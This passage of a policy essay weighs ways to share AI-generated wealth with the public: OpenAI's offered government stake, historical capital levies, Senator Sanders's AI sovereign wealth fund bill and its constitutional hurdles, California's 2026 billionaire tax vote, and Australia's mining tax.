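If OpenAI became a hundred times more valuable, it would be worth about $85 trillion, nearly three times what the United States now produces in a year. Each American would then receive about $630 a year at the higher rate and $63 at the lower one. Alaska's oil fund pays each resident around $1,000 a year, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. Even after hundredfold growth, a 5% stake in one company would not replace anybody's wages. Stakes in several companies would pay more, which is presumably why Altman wanted competitors to join.

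A 5% stake pays out whenever the company distributes profits, including ordinary profits that would never reach the windfall clause's 20% bracket. If the company in O'Keefe and colleagues' example paid out all of its $5 trillion, a 5% owner would get $250 billion, about half of what the clause would bring in. The clause would bring in more than the stake once profits pass about 1.3% of world output. But the clause's main attraction is that signing it costs very little unless the windfall comes, whereas the stake costs existing shareholders 5% of the company immediately.

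The talks were at a very early stage in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the government got its stake in Intel under a law on chip subsidies and no such law covers AI labs. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one with money in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a political move to win favor with the administration. Trump had said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public".

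No agreement had become public by early December, and according to a later report, Altman rejected the idea in private. No other AI company is known to have matched the offer. Anthropic's closest proposal is the investment accounts, which would give priority to people whose jobs are exposed to AI. These would spread ownership without requiring Anthropic to hand over 5% of the company.

### Amodei's warning to the rich

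Amodei has also tried to persuade wealthy people that early taxes are in their own interest. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, he called this a "pragmatic argument" and warned that billionaires who don't support a good tax will "get a bad version designed by a mob". Other rich technologists prefer to talk about abundance. Jeff Bezos, for example, wants the poorer half of Americans to pay no federal income tax, but says doubling his own taxes wouldn't help a teacher in Queens.

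The warning assumes that the mob would win. But if the owners of AI will be too powerful to tax, as the case for legislating first assumes, they have much less to fear from waiting. O'Keefe and colleagues face the same tension, since they predict both a public backlash and fierce resistance from companies. They reply that nobody knows which side would win, and that the fight would waste resources that an early agreement could save.

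Suppose the owners stand to gain 100 from AI, and a later political fight has an even chance of ending in a law that takes 60 of it. The fight would cost each side 5. The owners would then expect to lose 35, and the public would expect to gain 25. Both sides would do better to agree now on a payment between 25 and 35.

If everyone instead thinks the public has only a 10% chance of winning, the owners expect to lose 11 and the public expects to gain 1. Both sides still do better by settling early than by fighting, but the public can't get more than 11. If the public thinks its chances are even while the owners think they are 10%, the two sides can't reach a deal, because the public won't accept less than 25 and the owners won't offer more than 11. How much the owners will agree to now therefore depends on how likely they think it is that a later legislature could make them pay.

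## Can a government reach wealth that already exists?

People who want to wait assume that a later legislature could still take a large share of AI wealth, but those who want to legislate first doubt it, partly because the wealth's owners would by then have strong legal rights to it.

A legislature that acts after transformative AI arrives could still reach much of this wealth without taxing past gains. Shares are valuable because investors expect future profits, and Congress can tax those profits as companies earn them. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and Congress unexpectedly adds a permanent 20% tax on its profits. Its shares would fall to about $80 billion, and the current owners would bear that loss even though Congress taxed only future profits. A consumption tax also reaches old fortunes, but only when their owners spend them.

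The profits tax misses an early investor who sold before Congress acted, the consumption tax misses anyone who never spends the money, and neither gives the public any ownership. A government that wants to close these gaps can use a capital levy, a one-time tax on wealth that already exists.

### Why investors fear a second levy

Most taxes change what people do, because people can avoid them by working, saving or investing less. They cannot avoid a levy on the wealth they held last month in these ways. *One-off wealth taxes* (O'Donovan, 2021) explains that a government can therefore charge much higher rates than with a yearly wealth tax, provided the levy comes without warning and people believe it will not happen again.

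It is hard to make people believe that. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem, time inconsistency, in 1977. A plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best once people have acted on it. With a levy, it works like this:

1. An investor can spend 100 on a data center that will be worth 110 in a year. The government wants the data center, so it promises not to take any of it.
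2. The investor believes the promise and builds.
3. The government can now take half the value, 55, and the data center will keep running. Breaking the promise brings in money and costs nothing this year.
4. The next investor has seen this happen and expects to keep only 55, so the next data center doesn't get built and the government has nothing to tax.

Even a modest risk of a levy can stop the investment. If the investor thinks the chance of a levy is *p*, the data center is worth 110 − 55*p* on average, which is less than it cost once *p* is above about 18%. The owners don't trust the state to stop taking their wealth, much as the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model didn't trust the elite to keep paying.

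Keen (2013) warned on the International Monetary Fund's blog that the damage could spread to other taxes, because a government that imposes a surprise levy might also cancel the deductions it had promised for past investments. O'Donovan thinks this fear is exaggerated, because voters often push democratic governments to cut taxes on the wealthy. Iceland and Ireland extended temporary wealth taxes after the 2008 financial crisis, faced a backlash and soon let them expire. Investors are also less likely to expect a second levy if the first one paid for something exceptional, such as a war.

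Replacing most human work would also be exceptional, but it might take decades. If a government imposed a levy halfway through, AI companies would still be raising money for more data centers and their value might still be growing quickly, so investors would have good reason to expect another levy.

### Why most levies failed and Japan's succeeded

In *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989), the best-known history of these taxes, Eichengreen argues that a levy need not discourage saving, even if it might be repeated, as long as it responds to an event that people had anticipated, that outsiders can verify and that the government can't bring about itself. But in practice, property owners resist, and in the time democracies take to overcome that resistance, owners move their money abroad and the emergency that justified the levy fades.

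This happened repeatedly after the First World War. O'Donovan reports that the German and Austrian levies drove a lot of capital abroad, that Hungary soon repealed its levy after landowners and farmers united against it, and that Czechoslovakia's levy raised about half of what the government had expected. *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment* (Brassac, 2026) reports that Eichengreen still rated the Czechoslovak levy a marginal success. Czechoslovakia had acted quickly and restricted the movement of capital, and the levy fell largely on an ethnic German minority.

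Eichengreen's example of a clearly successful capital levy is Japan's after the Second World War. In November 1945 the American occupation authorities ordered the Japanese government to tax wartime profits, according to the National Diet Library's *Economic Reconstruction*. The capital levy that followed in 1946 and 1947 fell mainly on the richest 2% or 3% of the population and raised more than 10% of national income in the year of collection. To deter dishonest valuations, the government could buy an asset at the owner's declared value if that value was suspiciously low.

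A foreign occupying army imposed Japan's levy, so owners couldn't delay it by lobbying, and investors had less reason to distrust later Japanese governments. If a levy works only under these conditions, people who want to wait until after transformative AI to share the wealth can't count on one.

O'Donovan and Brassac both object that Eichengreen left out Europe's levies after the Second World War. The largest was in West Germany, where an elected parliament passed it in 1952 after long negotiations. It took 50% of the wealth people held in June 1948 and gave them 30 years to pay. Someone with 100,000 marks in 1948 owed 50,000, or about 1,670 a year before interest. Total liabilities came to roughly 60% of national income. The levy was more popular because the money helped build housing and compensate people who had lost property in the war.

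The West German levy shows that a levy can still work after a long public debate if the law taxes what people owned on a date before the debate. But owners also had few ways to move money abroad, since governments at the time restricted capital flows. The United States has no such general restrictions today.

France did less well with its 1945 levy, which took up to 20% of a person's wealth and up to 100% of very large wartime gains. Taxpayers owed about 12% of national income, but they paid in installments while prices rose by around 50% a year, and their payments were worth about 3.2% of national income. Brassac still considers the levy fairly successful, because the government had never expected much revenue.

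A debt fixed in cash also matters less if the assets grow. The West German levy raised more than 2.3% of national output a year at the start, but less than 1% by the early 1960s. A cash levy fixed on the basis of AI companies' 2020 values would have missed most of the wealth they have gained since.

### What the Sanders bill would take

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) avoids this problem by taking payment in shares. Any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI would have to give the government half its equity. The bill's definition of AI covers large data centers, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust as training methods improve. The bill would therefore reach chipmakers and robot manufacturers as well as companies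 such as OpenAI.

The shares would have to be new. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would have to create another 100 and give them to the government, which would then own 100 out of 200. Handing over 50 existing shares would not satisfy the bill. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as large a stake in the company.

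A company with other lines of business would have to separate its AI business within 90 days, so that the public would own half of only the AI business. Google, for instance, would have to separate AI from its search engine, although it now uses AI throughout search. By comparison, the breakup of the Bell telephone system took nearly two years after the company agreed to it.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, subject to Senate approval, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on direct payments, health care, housing and similar purposes.

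Companies would have to pay this tax again whenever they issued shares, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose a company is worth 1,000 after the first payment, so the fund and the private owners each hold 500. It then sells shares to new investors to raise 100 for a project, and must give the fund the same number of shares. If the project adds exactly 100 to the company's value, the fund owns half of 1,100, or 550. The new investors hold 100, which leaves the earlier private owners with 450. Those earlier owners break even only if the project adds 200, twice what it cost.

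The company could avoid this by borrowing the money or using its own profits, because the fund would then bear half the cost and receive half the gain. But young AI companies often have no profits, and lenders may consider them too risky. The tax would also apply to shares given to employees, and to any new company that reached $200 million in AI sales. It would therefore discourage some future investment, an effect that a true surprise levy is meant to avoid. Congress could partly fix this problem by exempting shares that companies sell for cash after the first payment, though the public's stake would then shrink over time.

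### Would everyone get $1,000?

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promises a first payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 each for about 340 million people. But these payments would use up the fund's whole 5 percent payout, leaving nothing for health care or housing.

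The source of the cash is much less clear. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI companies aren't profitable. Private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is more than the nearly $600 billion that forecasters expected for all AI investment in the United States in 2026. At the usual dividend yield for technology shares, about 0.5%, a $7 trillion stake would bring the fund $35 billion, or about $103 per person.

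The $7 trillion is also uncertain. An AI business that is still part of a larger company has no market value of its own to look up, and investors might pay less for companies whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit. The senator's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses rather than the government. But the fund would own half of the companies, so it would bear half of any loss. If share prices fell by half, a 5% payout would be about $515 per person.

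### Why payment in shares helps

Shares are still a better way to pay this tax than cash. At its July valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would owe $426 billion under a 50% cash levy, far more cash than it could plausibly have. It would have to borrow heavily or sell an enormous number of shares to pay. If every AI company did this at once, share prices would collapse. For this reason, O'Donovan recommends payment in installments or in assets.

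Payment in shares also makes it less important to agree on a price. With a cash levy, a private company worth somewhere between $500 billion and $900 billion could spend years in court arguing for the lower figure, with up to $200 billion of tax at stake. A levy in shares would take half the company, whatever it is worth. The Treasury would still have to estimate the value of private companies to calculate the annual payout, but a mistake would affect only that payout, and the Treasury could correct it the following year.

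Two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposed this design in *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025). They point out that a tax paid in shares reaches technology companies immediately, while an income tax reaches them late because they often report losses for years as they grow. Large companies also already know how to issue stock. Unlike a cash tax, a tax in shares would give the public votes and inside information about the companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider co-ownership fair because AI companies trained their models on the public's writing, images and conversations without permission.

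The professors also answer the objection that AI might be a bubble. Bearer-Friend told GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert* (2026) that the new tax would add to existing ones, so the government would not depend on it if the companies failed. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* argues that a law with published rules would be better than the voluntary stakes that President Trump and Sam Altman have discussed, because the public might never learn what the companies got in return.

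The original proposal was milder than the bill. Bearer-Friend and Polcz didn't propose a rate, and wrote that they did not envision the government holding a controlling stake. With a 50% stake, the government could block any decision that needed a majority of votes, and could pass one with the support of a single private shareholder. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also conceded that diluting investors would reduce investment in AI.

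Supporters often cite Norway and Alaska as precedents for the fund. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute replies that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds received money from resources their governments already owned or controlled, so they are precedents for managing public wealth, not for acquiring it from private owners (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

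### What the US Constitution allows

The Congressional Research Service says that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill in court. Congress can legally tax future profits, the gain when an investor sells shares, and sales of goods and services. Legal difficulties arise when it taxes retroactively or taxes ownership itself.

**Retroactivity.** Congress can apply tax changes to the recent past. The leading case, *United States v. Carlton* (1994), concerned a new deduction for estates that sold stock to an employee ownership plan. An executor bought shares after the owner's death and sold them to such a plan two days later, at a loss, to save the estate about $2.5 million in tax. Congress closed the loophole a year later and applied the change to earlier sales. The Supreme Court upheld the change because Congress had a legitimate purpose, chose a rational way to pursue it,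 and reached back only a little over a year.

It is unclear how much further back Congress could go. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that reaching back much more than a year would raise serious constitutional questions. The Court also left room for stricter limits on a "wholly new tax", and many sharing laws would create one. A tax announced in 2035 on AI profits from 2027 would therefore be legally risky. The Sanders bill largely avoids this problem because it would tax equity that exists after the law takes effect, even though that wealth built up earlier.

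Under American tax law, someone whose shares rise from $1 million to $1 billion owes no income tax on the gain until they sell. An economist would count this unrealized gain as income each year, as the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) explains. It is unsettled whether Congress could tax it each year as income.

The Supreme Court came close to this question in *Moore v. United States* (2024). Charles and Kathleen Moore owned about 13% of an Indian company that sold tools to farmers. The company had made profits for years but had paid the couple nothing, and under a 2017 law they owed $14,729 in tax on their share of those profits. The Court ruled against the Moores 7–2, reasoning that the company had received the income and that Congress could treat the shareholders as having received it too. The majority expressly declined to decide whether Congress could tax a rise in the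 price of shares. Four of the nine justices indicated that income must be realized before Congress can tax it as income, so those four would probably vote against a yearly tax on unrealized AI gains.

**Apportionment.** The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, a rule that no sensible wealth tax could follow. Suppose Congress wants to raise $2 billion from AI shareholders in two states with equal populations. Each state must contribute $1 billion. If residents of one state own $100 billion of shares and residents of the other own $5 billion, the first group pays 1% of their shares' value and the second pays 20%.

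This rule doesn't apply to income taxes, which the Sixteenth Amendment exempts, or to excise taxes, which fall on activities or sales. A tax on land is clearly direct, and the Court in *Moore* described direct taxes as taxes on persons or property. A general wealth tax would therefore be at serious risk of being struck down. The Sanders bill is labeled an excise tax on AI activity, and the Supreme Court accepted a 1909 tax on doing business as a corporation as an excise. But that tax was 1% of income, while the Sanders tax would take half the ownership. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that their own tax might qualify as an excise but would probably look like a property tax in economic effect.

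**Takings.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property that it takes for public use. An ordinary tax isn't a taking, because otherwise the government would have to refund every tax. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a compulsory transfer of new shares as a tax.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that it should, because shareholders would keep their old shares, though those shares would be worth less. They rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland make oyster packers pay a tax in empty shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. But the Court read that case more narrowly in 2015, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. A federal program had required raisin growers to give up part of their crop, in one year 47% of it, to keep prices high. The Court held that this was a taking. It said the Maryland case was different because wild oysters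 had belonged to the state to begin with.

The raisin program was not a tax and did not involve shares. But according to legal scholarship cited by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, a charge looks more like a taking when it singles out particular owners, demands a specific piece of property, or reserves the proceeds for a particular purpose. The Sanders bill does all three to some degree, because it would apply to one industry, demand shares in each company, and place them in a special fund. The bill is easier to defend where the stock is publicly traded, because such stock is close to cash and stock in a private company is not.

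An early law would have some legal advantages. Investors who bought shares after a tax passed could hardly say it had surprised them, and the price they paid would already reflect it. A company that traded shares for a subsidy while it still needed one would have a much weaker claim that the government had taken its property.

### Two taxes that did reach past gains

Governments have taxed old gains in peacetime without taking ownership. Britain did it in 1997, soon after the Labour Party won power. Earlier Conservative governments had sold state-owned utilities to private investors, and Labour argued that they had sold them too cheaply. It promised a windfall tax before the election, then charged each company 23% of the difference between what it had turned out to be worth and its price when the state sold it:

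tax = 23% × (9 × average yearly profit − sale price)

The average covered up to four years after the sale, and multiplying it by nine gave an estimate of the company's value. Suppose the state sold a water company for £1 billion, and the company then earned £200 million a year. The formula would value it at £1.8 billion, £800 million more than the sale price, so the company would owe 23% of the difference, or £184 million. For a company with four full years of profits, this equalled a tax of about 52% on profits above a certain level.

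The tax raised about £5.2 billion, which mostly paid for programs to help unemployed people find work. The companies had known for some time that it was likely, but they couldn't reduce it by changing their behavior, because the formula used profits they had already earned. They also couldn't move their water pipes and power lines to another country. However, the tax fell on whoever owned the companies in 1997. Some of the people who had bought shares cheaply from the state had already sold them at a profit, and American companies had bought several of the electricity suppliers.

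Like these utilities, AI companies have made huge gains for their owners, partly with the help of public resources. But the state never owned AI companies, so there is no sale price to correct. The British formula would also collect nothing from a company that had made only losses in the years measured, however much its shares had gained. It would work better for a company such as Nvidia, which already earns large profits.

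The 2017 US tax that the Moores challenged reached even further back. American companies had kept an estimated $2.6 trillion of profits in foreign subsidiaries, because they owed US tax on most of this money only when they brought it home. Congress taxed the profits that had built up since 1987, whether or not the companies brought them back. The rate was 15.5% on cash and similar assets and 8% on the rest, and companies had eight years to pay. Congress's tax staff expected the tax to raise about $339 billion over ten years. Apple alone expected to pay about $38 billion.

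Two details made the tax hard to escape. Companies had to measure their foreign profits on November 2, 2017, the day the bill appeared, and again at the end of the year, and pay on the larger amount. A company that moved its legal home abroad within ten years to avoid US tax could lose the low rates and owe 35%. The law could reach profits held by companies in Ireland or Bermuda because it taxed those companies' American shareholders, mostly large corporations.

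But many companies had good reason to support the 2017 tax. The old law could have charged them up to 35% when they brought their foreign profits home, so the new tax gave them a large discount, along with a lower rate on future profits. Those foreign profits had also appeared in company accounts, whereas much of today's AI wealth consists of rising share prices. A similar tax on AI would require valuing gains that no company has yet earned, and the owners of AI wealth would get no discount on an older tax bill.

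Mobility is the other important difference. An AI company's data centers are hard to move, but its models are files, and its researchers can work in other countries. The Sanders bill would still treat a company that moved its legal home abroad as American if its former shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. The bill makes an exception for a company with substantial business in its new home country. Owners can move too, as some billionaires did when California considered a wealth tax, but leaving the country helps them less than leaving a state. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and rich people who give up their citizenship may owe tax on their unrealized gains.

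It is harder to stop a new company from starting in another country. As with the windfall clause, researchers could leave to found one, perhaps in Canada or Singapore with investors who had never owned shares in the old company. The American government would keep its shares in the old company, but those shares might lose most of their value if the new company built better models.

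## Can the wealthy block a later law?

Even a tax that the courts would uphold has to win a vote first. People who want to legislate early expect the owners of AI to become rich enough to block such a tax, while people who want to wait expect voters to outnumber the owners. Past attempts to tax large fortunes give some idea of who is right. The latest, in California in November 2026, would have taxed founders of companies that now build AI, among others.

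### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have charged every Californian worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth, whether or not the money came from AI. A health care workers' union proposed it to replace federal funding that Congress had cut, and 90% of the revenue would have gone to health care. But voters faced a choice much like the one that might follow transformative AI, because a few people had recently become far richer and everyone else could vote to tax them. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, counts about 250 billionaires in the state, with more than $2 trillion between them. Supporters pointed out that this wealth had grown 144% in three years, according to the Hoover Institution's summary of their case in *PROP 40*. Mark Zuckerberg, who is worth around $200 billion, would have owed about $10 billion.

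Voters rejected the tax, with 5.79 million (52.9%) against and 5.16 million in favor as of the November 9 count, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Those figures could still change slightly because the state has until December 11 to publish certified results, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results*.

Wealthy opponents of California's proposed tax on billionaires' wealth gave $378.4 million to defeat it and promote rival measures, while supporters raised $33.5 million (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave about $102 million. The main opposing committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million (ABC News, 2026, *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires*).

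These are enormous sums for a campaign, but the donors could easily justify them. For someone with Zuckerberg's fortune, reducing the chance of the tax by one percentage point is worth about $100 million. Opponents together contributed less than 1% of what billionaires would have owed under one of the lower estimates, in which the tax raised $40 billion.

It is harder to tell how many votes the money changed. In a UC Berkeley poll that Newsweek reported in October, 45% of registered voters supported the tax, 43% opposed it and 12% were undecided. By the election, the yes side had gained about 2 points and the no side about 10. *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* (Kiernan, 2026) describes a barrage of ads, text messages and mailers claiming that the tax was a step toward taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts. The union had little money left to answer them. Turnout could also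 explain part of the shift, since roughly seven in ten voters aged 65 or older opposed the tax, and older people vote more reliably.

Even among voters with household incomes under $100,000, only about half supported the tax, according to the poll that ABC News cites. A majority of California voters rejected the tax, which would have taken 5% from about 250 people. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, the poorer majority votes for the highest tax that owners can't escape.

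### The ban that passed

Brin and other wealthy opponents also paid for two measures of their own. When Californians approve two conflicting measures, the one with more yes votes generally prevails, so a rival measure could have canceled the tax even if most voters had approved it. Even before anyone voted, the rival measures hurt the union by forcing it to spend most of its available funds on collecting signatures, according to Kiernan.

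Voters rejected one of them, Proposition 41, which would have required audits of programs that receive money from new special taxes. They approved the other, Proposition 42, which led by 2.6 percentage points with an estimated 96% of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026).

Proposition 42 amends California's constitution to ban new taxes on owning financial assets, businesses, intellectual property and other personal property. It also bans most retroactive taxes, including those based on where people lived before the law took effect. It doesn't change real estate taxes or existing income taxes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*.

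Billionaires put $159 million into Proposition 42, as Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) report in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*. Supporters, including firefighters' and police unions, advertised it as a way to protect pensions. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also endorsed it.

Voters can still override the ban with another ballot measure. Amending the constitution again takes only a simple majority, which Proposition 40 needed anyway because it was itself a constitutional amendment. Its sponsors say they will try again in 2028 if the state doesn't protect patients. The ban restricts the legislature more, because legislators can no longer pass a tax on assets without going back to the voters. Yu and colleagues point out that many Democratic leaders had said they wanted the wealthy to pay more but disliked how Proposition 40 was written. Those leaders can't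 now pass a better-designed asset tax by themselves.

California can still tax AI profits or AI services, and a state constitution can't bind Congress. But a Californian version of Senator Sanders's levy on shares might well violate the ban.

### Departures and disputed revenue

Many opponents of the tax weren't billionaires and had no wish to protect them, but worried that billionaires would leave and California would lose their future income tax payments. To prevent this, Proposition 40 would have applied to any billionaire living in California on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote. But its sponsors filed it 77 days before that date, which gave billionaires time to leave.

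According to the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center, at least six of them publicly left in those 77 days, including Brin and Google's other founder, Larry Page. Together the six had about $536 billion, close to 30% of the wealth the tax was meant to reach. At a 5% rate, their departure would have cost the state about $27 billion. CalTax's *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion* (2026) counted nine publicly identified departures by April.

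It is unclear whether these people would have escaped the tax. California looks at many factors to decide where somebody lives, so buying a house in Florida doesn't settle the matter. The drafters thought 77 days was too short to complete a move. The Hoover Institution itself remarks that people certain of winning a residency dispute would not have needed to spend so much on defeating the measure.

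Zuckerberg agreed in a deal with Meta to stay in California for eight years. In return, he receives non-voting shares that he can sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company. So even a founder whose wealth is mostly in one company had a way to pay.

Estimates of the revenue differ mainly because economists made different assumptions about who would leave.

- The drafters expected around $100 billion over five years. They assumed that billionaires would avoid or evade tax on only 10% of the wealth it covered.
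- The Hoover Institution's voter guide expected about $40 billion, followed by enough lost income tax to leave the state at least $25 billion worse off. It treated the lost income tax as permanent and growing. A separate Hoover paper, which Newsweek cites, put the initial revenue at about $30 billion and the net loss at $38.9 billion.
- The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst’s Office, in *Proposition 40*, expected tens of billions of dollars, with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax afterward.
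- The California Tax Foundation, whose study CalTax published, expected the state to lose between $3.53 billion and $4.49 billion a year.

If the tax raised $40 billion and the state then lost $1 billion a year, the losses would take 40 years to cancel the gain, or longer if the state earned interest on the money. At $4 billion a year, they would take 10 years. The high estimates of the loss look doubtful, because Fortune (2026) reports that all of California's billionaires together paid $4.1 billion in income tax the previous year. To lose $4.49 billion, the state would have to lose tax from other people as well, for instance if start-ups followed their investors to Texas.

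Past moves are only a rough guide. When California raised its top income tax rates in 2012, about 535 of the nearly 67,000 households affected left because of it, according to research cited by the California Budget & Policy Center. Studies of Spain and Switzerland found that raising a wealth tax by one percentage point reduced the number of people paying it by about 8% to 10%, though some only pretended to move. But those taxes were yearly and applied in small regions, while Proposition 40 was a single payment tied to a past date.

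The threat to leave helped opponents even though nobody could say how large the loss would be. Newsom used it to argue against the state tax while supporting a national minimum tax on the very rich. A national tax would be harder to escape by moving, but it would face opponents from every state.

### Why voters kept another tax on the rich

In the same election, Californians approved Proposition 3, which makes an existing tax on high incomes permanent. The tax applies to individuals earning more than about $371,000 and raises $5 billion to $15 billion a year, according to the California Secretary of State's *PROP 3*. Voters first approved these rates as a temporary measure in 2012 and extended them in 2016. They would otherwise have expired in 2031. *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026) describes voters as wanting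 to tax the rich only some of the time.

One explanation is that keeping a tax is easier than creating one. Supporters of Proposition 3 could promise to fund schools "without raising your taxes". Supporters of a new tax can say that only to people who won't owe it. Proposition 3's supporters also didn't have to predict whether high earners would leave, because the rates had been in force for 14 years and the number of people in the top brackets had grown significantly in that time.

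The voting record loosely fits this explanation. Californians created new taxes on high incomes in 2004 and 2012, then rejected new taxes on the rich in 2022 and 2026. They kept the 2012 rates both times the question came up. These six votes are far too few to be sure of the explanation.

The governor's position fits the results at least as well. In 2012, Governor Jerry Brown campaigned for the new income tax, and it passed. In 2022, Governor Gavin Newsom opposed a tax on incomes above $2 million that would have funded electric car rebates and wildfire prevention. PBS SoCal's *Why California’s Environmentally-Conscious, Tax-the-Rich Voters Killed Prop 30* describes an unambiguous defeat, although only about 43,000 people would have paid the tax. A campaigner for the tax told KQED that it had won 40% of the vote despite "a record number of billionaires against it", and that Newsom's opposition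 had contributed to the loss.

Groups that usually support such taxes also opposed Proposition 40, the billionaire tax. The California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates supported Proposition 3 but opposed Proposition 40. The billionaire tax would have bypassed the state's guaranteed minimum for schools and given education and food programs only 10% of the money. Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association belonged to a coalition that worried about how the state would divide the revenue and about losing rich taxpayers. A building trades council also opposed the tax. A one-time tax was an awkward way to pay for health care, since the federal cuts would continue after the money ran out.

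The columnist Dan Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees the result as part of a long tradition of Californians using ballot measures to reject or limit taxes. But the taxes on high incomes that voters approved in 2004, 2012, 2016 and 2026 don't fit that tradition well.

If voters do find it easier to keep taxes than to create them, a sharing law passed now at a low rate could benefit. Its supporters could later defend a tax that was already working, and its opponents would find it harder to scare voters with predictions about it. But supporters would still have to win a vote on a higher rate to raise much more money.

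### Australia's mining tax

Australian mining companies defeated a tax on iron ore even though they couldn't threaten to move the deposits to another country. In May 2010, Prime Minister Kevin Rudd's Labor government announced a Resource Super Profits Tax. Demand from China had made mining extremely profitable, and the minerals belonged to the public, so the case for sharing the profits was much clearer than it would be for AI.

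From July 2012, the tax would have taken 40% of a mine's profits above a set return on the capital invested. That return was the interest rate on long-term government bonds, then about 6%. The government would also have borne 40% of any losses. This design was close to the tax on rents that Korinek and Lockwood favor. The government expected the tax to raise A$12 billion in its first two years.

Mining companies replied that nobody would build a risky mine for the return on a government bond. They also objected that the tax would apply to mines they had already built. In less than two months they spent about A$22 million on advertising, roughly 0.2% of the revenue at stake. The government set aside A$38 million for its own advertisements, so it didn't lose for lack of money.

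In June, Labor replaced Rudd with Julia Gillard, partly because of the mining campaign and partly because he had already lost support by shelving a plan to make companies pay for carbon emissions. Gillard negotiated with the three largest mining companies, BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata, and announced a weaker tax about a week after taking office.

| | Announced in May 2010 | In force from July 2012 |
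|---|---|---|
| Minerals covered | Nearly all | Iron ore and coal |
| Effective rate | 40% | 22.5% |
| Return left untaxed | Bond rate | Bond rate plus 7 percentage points |
| Revenue expected in the first two years | A$12 billion | A$10.5 billion |

Suppose a new mine costs A$1 billion and earns A$300 million a year, and each tax exempts its stated return every year. With a bond rate of 6%, the original tax collects 40% of A$240 million, or A$96 million a year. The replacement collects 22.5% of A$170 million, or about A$38 million.

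Existing mines got an even better deal, because companies could deduct their mines' May 2010 market value over up to 25 years. That value already reflected the boom, so the law largely exempted the gains that had made the tax attractive. An AI tax with the same rule would let a company deduct its market value on the day the government announced the tax.

The replacement raised A$126 million in its first six months, though the government had forecast A$2 billion for the year. Iron ore prices had fallen, and companies could subtract their state royalties, some of which had gone up. Few people defended the tax because it raised so little. Tony Abbott's conservative coalition won the 2013 election after promising to abolish it, and parliament repealed it in September 2014 with the help of a small party whose leader, Clive Palmer, owned mining interests.

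Australia is stronger evidence than California that an industry can block a law, because the companies couldn't move the mines and the government had a way to pass the tax through parliament. It is also some evidence that existing taxes aren't safe. But governments sometimes win these fights. Norway introduced a special tax on oil profits in 1975, after the price of oil had roughly quadrupled, and still collects it. Australia has taxed offshore petroleum profits since the 1980s. The tax initially left out the large fields already in production, so there were fewer existing profits to fight over.

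### War and taxes on the rich

Single cases can't show whether the wealthy usually prevail. For *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected top income and inheritance tax rates over about two centuries in 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America.

One study tested several explanations for high taxes on the rich and found little support for two of them. If democracy were the main cause, rates should have risen after poorer people gained the vote, but several countries had nearly universal male suffrage for decades before 1914 and still taxed top incomes at under 10%. Rates also did not reliably rise after the rich pulled further ahead, as they should have if voters were responding to inequality.

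War explained much more, provided that the country raised a mass army, which Scheve and Stasavage defined as at least 2% of its population. They compared how tax rates changed in countries that mobilized for the First World War and in countries that didn't. Looking at changes within each country made them less likely to mistake a lasting national difference, such as a stronger tradition of taxation, for an effect of the war. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and France's rose from 2% to 50% between 1915 and 1920. Rates rose much less in countries that stayed out of the war.

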